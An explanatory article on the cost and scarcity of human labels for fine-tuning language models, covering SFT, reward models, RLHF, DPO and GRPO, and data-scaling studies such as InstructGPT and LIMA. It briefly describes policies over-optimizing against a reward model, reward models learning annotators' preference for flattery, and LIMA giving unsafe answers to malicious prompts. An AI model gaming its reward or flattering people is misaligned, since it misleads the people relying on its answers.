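# Cost and scarcity of high-quality human supervision for fine-tuning language models

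## How fine-tuning uses human supervision

Human supervision is the work people do to show a machine learning model what its output should be. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need it mostly for *fine-tuning*. A language model first learns from a vast amount of existing text, which nobody has to mark up by hand. Fine-tuning then trains it further, changing its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it behaves as its developers want. For this stage, people write example answers, pick the better of two answers, score answers and correct them. Each piece of supervision is a *label*, and the people paid to produce labels are *annotators*. Good labels are expensive, people able to produce them are hard to find in many subjects, and a set of labels becomes less useful as the model and the world change. These problems arise largely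 from how training uses labels.

Most accounts start with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps: train the model on answers that people wrote, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the first model to score well with the second. This became the template for much of what followed, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Recipes have since grown longer, and developers have moved much of the computing to tasks that a program can check, but the original steps are still recognisable.

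### What a pre-trained model can and cannot do

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by choosing one, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights so that these probabilities fit real text. According to Lambert, it usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting *pre-trained model*, or base model, can contain any knowledge that helps predict text, from spelling to chemistry.

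Predicting text is a different task from answering people, though. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, attributes GPT-3's failings partly to this mismatch. In one of its samples, the prompt asks for the moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar assignments on gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. That is a reasonable guess about what comes next on a web page, since such prompts often appear in lists of exercises. InstructGPT instead began to explain that people went to the moon.

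Lambert gives a milder example. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, a base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model, gave the right name but went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a fine-tuned model, also gave the right name, then added the dates of the president's two terms and stopped.

OpenAI described its fine-tuning procedure as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and noted that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. The *superficial alignment hypothesis* is a stronger version of this idea. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that later stages only bring that knowledge out. Recent evidence supports much of this hypothesis. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the whole model fails to add missing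 retrieval and reasoning skills unless it runs for about as long as pre-training did, which makes it effectively more pre-training. The paper allows that long runs of reinforcement learning can expand what a model can do, though Lambert considers it an open question whether such runs teach new abilities or draw out old ones.

Fine-tuning may still do more than the word "superficial" suggests. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their fine-tuned versions. It checked each model's answers against those of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states. In every model, the probes identified whether a negated statement was true with perfect or near-perfect accuracy. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, and fine-tuning corrected that. But fine-tuning made answers worse on average when the models judged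 whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although their internal states contained that information too. A comparatively small amount of supervision can therefore change how a model uses much of its stored knowledge, which is why human labels can have effects out of proportion to their number and why bad labels do harm.

### Learning from a written answer

Suppose an annotator receives the moon-landing prompt and writes: "Some people flew to the moon in a big rocket. Two of them walked on it, picked up rocks and came home." This is a *demonstration*, an example answer for the model to reproduce. Training on demonstrations is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), and it minimises this loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the examples:

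$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y)}\ \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the annotator's answer, which has $n$ tokens. $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ are all the answer's tokens before it. $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with those weights gives to a token. The outer sum runs over all the demonstrations. (The model in training is also known as the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions. Here the actions are answers.)

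If the model gives the first word, "Some", a probability of 0.01, that word adds 4.6 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it would add only 0.7. Training computes the *gradient*, which gives the direction to move each weight to lower the total loss, then moves every weight slightly in that direction and goes on to the next batch of examples. Developers also wrap each example in special markers that separate the user's text from the answer. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that a text-completion model trained on enough of these examples learns to continue the text after the answer marker with an answer.

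The loss measures how closely the model matches one person's wording, which is only a proxy for quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass through the demonstrations, their model's predictions of unseen demonstrations began to get worse, which is usually a sign to stop training. They made sixteen passes anyway, because human ratings of the model's answers kept improving.

### Learning from comparisons

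After SFT, the model actually answers the moon-landing prompt, but some of its answers are better than others. Answer A might be a correct paragraph about the Apollo program, a lunar descent and the collection of samples, while answer B tells the same story in words a small child would know. An annotator who reads both picks B. This judgment is a *preference comparison*. Developers collect such comparisons because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert observes in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparisons also work without a formula for "suitable for a six-year-old".

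A person can't read every answer that the model will produce during training, so developers fit a *reward model* to the comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs out of an SFT model by replacing the last layer, which normally outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they relied on a standard statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model:

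$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one; the left side is the probability that a judge prefers the first to the second. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with weights $\phi$, $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, and $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any such difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of the following loss over all comparisons:

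$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Suppose an early reward model scores the technical moon answer A at 1.2 and the simple answer B at 0.4, and the annotator picks B. The winner's score minus the loser's is −0.8, so the model's predicted probability that the annotator picks B is $\sigma(-0.8) = 0.31$, and the loss is $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$. Training raises B's score and lowers A's, and the gradient for each score has magnitude one minus the predicted probability, here 0.69. A step size of 0.5 applied directly to the scores would move B to 0.745 and A to 0.855, raising the predicted probability of B to 0.47. Real training changes the model's weights instead, so the scores of similar answers to other prompts also shift, which is what makes a reward model useful. If the two initial scores had been swapped, the gradient magnitude would have been only 0.31, so a comparison that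 the model already predicts well changes it little.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A reward model therefore has no natural zero, and a high score doesn't mean that an answer is good in any absolute sense. Lambert notes that the chosen answer can be wrong and still be a useful label, as long as it is better than the alternative. The size of the gap reflects how divided the annotators are. If seven in ten pick B, the loss is lowest when B leads by $\log(7/3)$, about 0.85. If they split evenly, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

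To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training pairs too closely and predicting new ones poorly. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this.

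### Training against the reward model

The third step needs prompts but no further human labels. The policy writes an answer to the moon prompt, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

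The first term is the average score ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average) over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ that the policy produces. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the model produced by SFT. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty reduces the reward by half a point for an answer that the policy has made about 150 times as likely as it was under the reference model.

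The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, learned from the kind of answers the SFT model writes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy among answers that the reward model can score accurately and preserves some variety. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers that score well but read badly, which is called over-optimization.

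The score arrives only when the answer is complete, and one can't differentiate through the choice of words, so developers use an indirect method. In the notation of Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, with the prompt and answer written as above, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

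where $J$ is the average reward and $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest. $\hat{A}$, the *advantage*, says how much better the answer scored than some baseline expectation. If it is positive, the update makes the answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. InstructGPT used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that estimates the baseline with yet another model and limits how far the policy can move in one update.

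The results made the method famous. Ouyang and colleagues report that annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Some scores on standard language tests fell, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training updates into the training.

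*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy $\pi_r$ that maximises the objective above satisfies

$$\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, take the reference model and multiply each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

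$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$, being the same for both answers, cancels. Write $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$ for what remains, the reward that the policy in training implies. The loss then needs only the policy, the reference model and the comparisons:

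$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\left(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\right)$$

For the moon prompt, where the annotator chose B over A, DPO directly raises the probability of B relative to A. It does so more strongly the more the policy's implied rewards favor A over B. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Lambert, who has used DPO on several models, estimates that it reaches about 80% or more of the final performance at a far lower cost. The saving is in computing and engineering, but DPO needs the same human comparisons as before.

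### Rewards from an automatic check

For some prompts nobody has to judge the answer. A program can compare the result of a sum with the known solution or run a piece of code against tests, and the outcome is a *verifiable reward*. Developers usually pair such rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, they receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

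$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where mean is the group's average reward and std its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Every token of the answer gets this same advantage. The group serves as its own baseline, so there is no need for the extra model that PPO trains. (The original paper took its rewards from a reward model, and the formula works with either source.)

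If two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are wrong, or when a human judge gives every answer the same mark.

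This happens often in practice. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the number of questions with all answers correct kept rising during training, so fewer and fewer questions had any effect. It drew extra questions and discarded those with uniform results. This was the last of several changes, and it raised the score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. Drawing extra questions takes more computing time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one success and one failure takes an average of $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ answers, where $p$ is the model's chance of success. That is 3 answers for $p = 0.5$, about 10 for 0.1 or 0.9, and about 100 for 0.01 or 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives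 larger advantages to questions with nearly uniform results. A correct answer has an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only one among sixteen, but 1 if half of them are correct.

People are still involved here, but earlier in the process. Yang and colleagues distinguish a human target attached to each task, such as the correct answer or a set of tests, from human judgment transferred into a reusable reward model. *DAPO* used 17,000 problems with known answers, collected partly by hand. A language model then rewrote questions so that each answer was a whole number that a simple rule could check.

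### What each kind of label conveys

*DeepSeekMath* describes all these methods as adjusting the probability of the tokens in an answer. The methods differ in where the answer comes from and in the coefficient that multiplies the adjustment. For a demonstration, a person supplies the answer and the coefficient is always 1. In the other methods, the model generates the answers, and the judgment or check determines the coefficient, which can be negative.

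A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses this limit to prove how many comparisons any method needs to recover a ranking. A comparison carries less information when its outcome is predictable. If the reward model already gives one answer a 95% chance of winning, the expected information is about 0.29 bits. A full ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits, because there are only 362,880 possible orders.

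A demonstration carries much more information by this measure. By the reasoning in *bits per sample*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, a model learns $-\log_2 p$ bits from seeing a correct token it had given probability $p$. If the annotator's moon answer has 25 tokens and the model gave each a probability of one in eight, the answer carries 75 bits. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, provides some indirect evidence that the difference is real. It describes a reinforcement-learning run on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 answers to each, which could have provided at most 320,000 bits, assuming one bit per answer. An add-on with only 3 million trainable numbers, attached to a model with 8 billion, learned as well as full training did. On large supervised datasets, small add-ons did not have enough capacity.

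Bits are a poor measure of value. Most of the 75 bits in the moon answer concern accidents of wording, such as "big rocket" where "tall rocket" would have done just as well. Raising the probability of this answer also lowers the probability of others, including equally good ones, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. A demonstration specifies every token of one acceptable answer, but the model has to learn from many examples what makes an answer acceptable. Demonstrations also contain no information about what is wrong with the model's own attempts. The single bit in a comparison directly concerns the quality of answers the model actually gives. If both answers are bad, however, it identifies the less bad one but doesn't show what a good one would be.

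The contrast is sharpest for long answers. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls it puzzling that reinforcement learning works at all when an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and end in one number. The explanation in *bits per sample* has two parts. First, the few bits in that number concern the task itself, while most of what a model learns from internet text is only loosely related to it. Second, pre-training has already made success likely enough that successes and failures both occur, which matters because a model that never succeeds learns almost nothing from being marked wrong.

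This suggests training on demonstrations first, until some of the model's answers are good, and then on comparisons. In robotics, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) proves that collecting demonstrations and then asking for well-chosen comparisons yields at least as much information about a person's preferences as the reverse order. The proof assumes a particular model of how people make choices, so it applies to language models more by analogy than as a formal result.

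### What makes supervision high-quality

"High-quality" is a loose term in this field for at least four properties of a set of labels: correctness, consistency between judges, relevance to the model's current outputs, and coverage of the cases that matter. A set of labels can have any of these properties without the others.

*Correctness* means that the label is right by the standard it represents, so a demonstration contains no mistakes and a preferred answer really is the better one. SFT has no defence against errors because it gives false sentences the same coefficient of 1 as true ones. In comparisons, a wrong label can have a larger effect than a right one. If the reward model correctly scores B above A by 0.8 and a careless annotator picks A, the coefficient is 0.69, compared with 0.31 if the annotator had picked B. Many errors are also systematic. Lambert lists preferences for long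 answers, certain kinds of formatting, appealing openings and flattery, which a reward model will learn as readily as anything else.

*Consistency* is how often different judges give the same label to the same answers. The annotators whom Ouyang and colleagues had screened and trained agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which the team considered quite high; chance agreement would be 50%. A reward model can't do much better than the people it imitates, and theirs predicted the choices of its own annotators with 72.4% accuracy and those of annotators it had not been trained on with 69.6%. Disagreement may come from carelessness, vague instructions or real differences in taste, but training on it shrinks the gap between the reward model's scores whatever the cause. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either, because annotators can all fall for the same confident mistake.

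A label is *relevant* when it concerns the kind of answers the model gives now. Labels on answers from the current version of the model are *on-policy data*, although for comparisons Lambert uses the term a little loosely, to include answers from closely related models. Relevance matters much more for comparisons than for demonstrations, because comparing two answers the model would never write doesn't show which of its actual answers is better. Labels become less relevant as training changes the model. *DeepSeekMath* warns that as the policy improves, the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise it, and tries retraining the reward model on fresh answers with a tenth of the old data mixed in.

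A set of labels has good *coverage* if, as a whole, it includes the kinds of prompt that the model will receive in use. Ouyang and colleagues tested the effect of poor coverage by fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two large collections of academic language tasks. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. The academic collections were weighted towards tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

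Gaps in the coverage of fine-tuning data can make a model worse. Laubrock added 2,000 correct judgments of whether a news text was written by a person or an AI to a model's fine-tuning data. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its judgments of chat messages reversed, and it tended to rate the human messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI ones.

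## How many labels fine-tuning needs

The number of labels fine-tuning needs depends on what the labels are meant to change. A thousand good demonstrations can turn a strong pre-trained model into a presentable chatbot. Teaching it to solve most school maths problems can take many thousands, and reward models keep improving with millions of comparisons. Estimates often differ because they measure different things.

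Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to produce the training data for InstructGPT. They trained the supervised fine-tuning model on 12,725 demonstrations and the reward model on rankings for 33,207 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, so the reward model learned from roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 prompts and no labels. The contractors wrote fewer than 12,725 separate demonstrations, because they often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the team turned it into several training examples by showing different selections of the worked examples.

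In InstructGPT's comparison, the training examples' coverage mattered far more than their number. Models trained on the academic collections FLAN and T0, with about a million examples each, did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the model trained on InstructGPT's demonstrations alone.

Comparable figures for current models are scarce. Lambert's *Preference Data* reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data. Teams also buy more labels than they use because they expect to discard much of what arrives in the first weeks of a contract.

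### The case for a thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They reasoned that if fine-tuning mainly teaches a model which style to answer in, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 demonstrations and no comparisons. The demonstrations were 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 stories from Reddit, 200 answers that the researchers wrote themselves, and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks.

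Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. LIMA's answer was as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also usually matched or beat the same LLaMA model trained instead on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples.

Further tests on a smaller LLaMA model suggested why. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, and varied questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" titles. Making the training set up to 16 times larger did nothing measurable. (ChatGPT did the grading.)

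The most persuasive result came from testing LIMA in conversation, since its 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues. It failed to follow the conversation within three exchanges in six of ten test chats. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model to converse, so it must already have had most of that ability.

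However, the count of one thousand examples understates the human work behind them. Each Stack Exchange answer needed a score of at least 10, so site users had cast at least 4,000 votes for the 400 answers. Zhou and colleagues also warn that composing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale, and that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. Only 13 of the examples showed how to refuse a harmful request, and the model gave unsafe responses to four of ten malicious prompts, including tips on sedating a neighbor's dog.

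### What LIMA's test left out

LIMA's test prompts mostly asked for things like advice, recipes and stories, and people judged the answers by preference, so the test would reveal little about whether a model can do maths. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, the LIMA copy solved 14.7% and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given the same instructions as LIMA's judges, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time and the maths copy's less than 1%.

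The gap reflects two kinds of error. The model had largely learned the required layout after about 100 maths examples, and further examples did little to improve the layout. Its reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 examples. LIMA was therefore right that a model can learn style from few labels, but its answers can still be wrong.

Across maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps, accuracy followed a power law:

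$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

In the formula $P = aD^{1/b}$, $P$ is accuracy in percent, $D$ is the number of demonstrations, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on maths, $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$, which gives 36% accuracy with 100 demonstrations, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. Each increase in accuracy by a factor of $2^{1/7.66}$, or about 1.09, requires twice as many demonstrations.

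Suppose a developer with 1,000 examples wants to halve the remaining error. The model gets 52% of problems wrong, so accuracy has to rise from 48% to 74%:

$$D = 1000 \times \left(\frac{74}{48}\right)^{7.66} \approx 28{,}000$$

The first thousand labels bring accuracy to 48%, and raising it another 26 points, to 74%, takes 27,000 more. For coding, where the fitted $b$ is 23.43, the same calculation gives 2.4 billion examples, so in practice adding more examples of the same kind will never reach the target.

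These are extrapolations, and the formula can't hold indefinitely, since it passes 100% on maths at about 280,000 examples. The constants also depend on the data. Raghavendra and colleagues trained the same model to follow instructions separately on Conifer, whose prompts contain explicit constraints like those in the test, and on Dolly, a more general collection. The fitted curves start at almost the same height, but 5,000 Conifer examples give 64%, while 15,000 Dolly examples give only 49%. Better-matched labels make the curve rise more steeply, and no realistic number of less well-matched labels can make up the difference.

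### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

These figures cover only demonstrations. A developer with a fixed labelling budget also has to decide how many labels should be comparisons. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studied this with over 1,000 fine-tuning runs on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of each budget, and comparisons made up the rest. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, trained with SFT and then DPO.

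Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best mixtures contained a growing share of comparisons, often three for every demonstration. The split could matter more than the total. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) did as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons). The larger set had more of both kinds, but the extra 15,000 labels didn't improve performance. The large number of demonstrations may even have reduced it.

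Leaving out demonstrations altogether gave worse results, especially in maths, where applying DPO directly to a pre-trained model brought little improvement even with 10,000 comparisons. Devoting less than 10% of the budget to demonstrations before DPO raised scores on benchmarks like GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

In one test question, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The pre-trained model gave only an answer, $200. The model trained on 10,000 comparisons wrote numbered steps, but they were nonsense and it kept repeating one line. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations set out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it, and got $94. Only the model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons got $104.

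The likely cause is DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, which here was the pre-trained model. That model often answered maths questions in a word or two, which is very different from a step-by-step solution. Lowering $\beta$, which reduces the penalty, helped slightly. A few demonstrations solve the problem more directly by changing the model DPO starts from. The first demonstrations helped more gradually on instruction following, which is more a matter of style.

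The main experiments treat all labels as costing the same. The paper also recalculates the results for maths and instruction following with a demonstration costing between one-fifth and ten times as much as a comparison. At most of these prices, it was still best to buy some demonstrations first and then mostly comparisons. Demonstrations were the better purchase only for small budgets or when they were much cheaper than comparisons. The table applies three price ratios to the two equally good mixtures above, with the cheaper kind of label costing one unit.

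| Price of a demonstration to a comparison | 1,250 demonstrations, 3,750 comparisons | 15,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 8 |
| 1 to 1 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 4 |
| 1 to 5 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 2 |

The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to every project. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights, each training run covered a single task, and GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers. In maths, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone. But the pattern also held for smaller models from both families and for a second preference method, and it fits the argument that comparisons are most useful once some of the model's answers are already good.

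### What more comparisons buy

If large budgets should go mostly to comparisons, the next thing to know is how long they keep paying off. An early estimate comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a formula to the accuracy with which a reward model predicts human choices about helpfulness:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

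Here $P$ is the number of weights in the reward model and $D$ is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the comparisons adds about one percentage point, as does making the reward model about four times larger. The fit was rough, and results on a separate summarisation dataset were too irregular to fit any simple formula.

Later work found no sign of a limit at much larger scales. *WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, trained reward models on 15 million preferences gathered from public forums. Error on held-out comparisons fell as a power law as data and model size increased. Starting from such a model also improved results on preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples, so cheap forum data can partly replace purchased labels.

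A better reward model is only useful if it improves the policy, and the gains there are smaller. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a policy with 9 billion weights on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose throughout, but scores on maths and coding benchmarks rose quickly at first and then barely moved. Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model. The average improvement on reasoning tasks was 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion weights and 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

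The experiment added prompts for the policy but left the reward model unchanged, so it doesn't show that more preference labels are unhelpful. When Hou and colleagues trained the reward model on more data, using up to 11,000 maths questions with as many as 40 labelled solutions each, it kept getting better at picking out correct solutions. For a given number of labels, having more questions with fewer solutions each worked better than having fewer questions with more solutions. These labels marked solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not carry over fully to matters of taste. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model are what limits the policy's improvement. They recommend as much varied data as possible for the reward model but only a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

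*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) supports the second half of that advice. Raising the proportion of newly collected prompts in training from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy noticeably worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an explanation for the slow gains. In a simplified model of RLHF, they prove a limit on how much training can raise the true quality of answers above the starting average:

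$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt, and $K$ is how far the policy may move from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. The second term reflects how many answers the labels cover. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit a new prompt, and at best the labels identify the best of these. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $n$ random answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. This limit is 3.7$\sigma$ with 1,000 suitable answers and 5.3$\sigma$ with a million, so a thousand times as many labels raise it by only about 40%.

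The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $K$ is 5, the gain can't exceed 3.2$\sigma$ no matter how many labels there are. If $K$ is too large for the number of labels, the policy can over-optimize. The paper therefore recommends letting the policy move further only in step with the logarithm of the label count.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the largest improvement each could produce. For the smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line explained 57%. A plain logarithm did almost equally well, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape. The shape also held when a third of the labels were randomly reversed. But the labels came from a large reward model, not people, and its judgments follow one fixed standard.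 Human judges disagree with each other and also make systematic mistakes, which more labels won't average out.

### Bringing out an ability and teaching a new one

Some of the smallest datasets have produced large gains in difficult reasoning. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 worked maths problems. It scored 57.1% on AIME, where earlier models trained on about a hundred times as many examples had scored 6.5%. *LIMR* (2025) reports that, in reinforcement learning with automatic checks, training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523.

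Ye and colleagues say their result depends on the model already having the relevant knowledge from pre-training. They note that Llama 3's pre-training included 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, twice as many as Llama 2 had for all subjects together. Their examples then show the model how to use that knowledge in long, careful solutions. The small dataset also took a lot of sorting to produce. The team started with tens of millions of problems, had existing models attempt the candidates, and kept 817 that even the strongest models rarely solved.

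"A few labels are enough" can therefore mean either that a few labels can bring out an ability the model already has or that they can teach it a new one. LIMA's 30 dialogues and LIMO's 817 problems are good evidence for the first claim. Neither experiment supports the second, and there is evidence against it, such as the finding that adding missing reasoning skills takes fine-tuning about as long as pre-training.

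The steady gains from thousands of maths examples might seem to prove that the model was learning something new. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, show why this doesn't follow. They measure how much information a model still needs for a task by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use the model's weights:

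$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{\mathsf{P}}\ \{\text{length}(\mathsf{P}) : \text{score}_T(\mathsf{P}_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\mathsf{P}_\theta$ the program with access to them. The program can contain a prompt, changes to the weights or compressed training examples, so the measure can compare all these ways of adapting a model. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for a strong result. But a model can have an ability that takes a lot of information to reach, and getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pre-trained could take megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, the same performance took a far shorter program.

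Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not whatever went into finding it, so a short program doesn't mean that few labels were needed. A developer might need many thousands of labels to find the right 151-kilobyte program.

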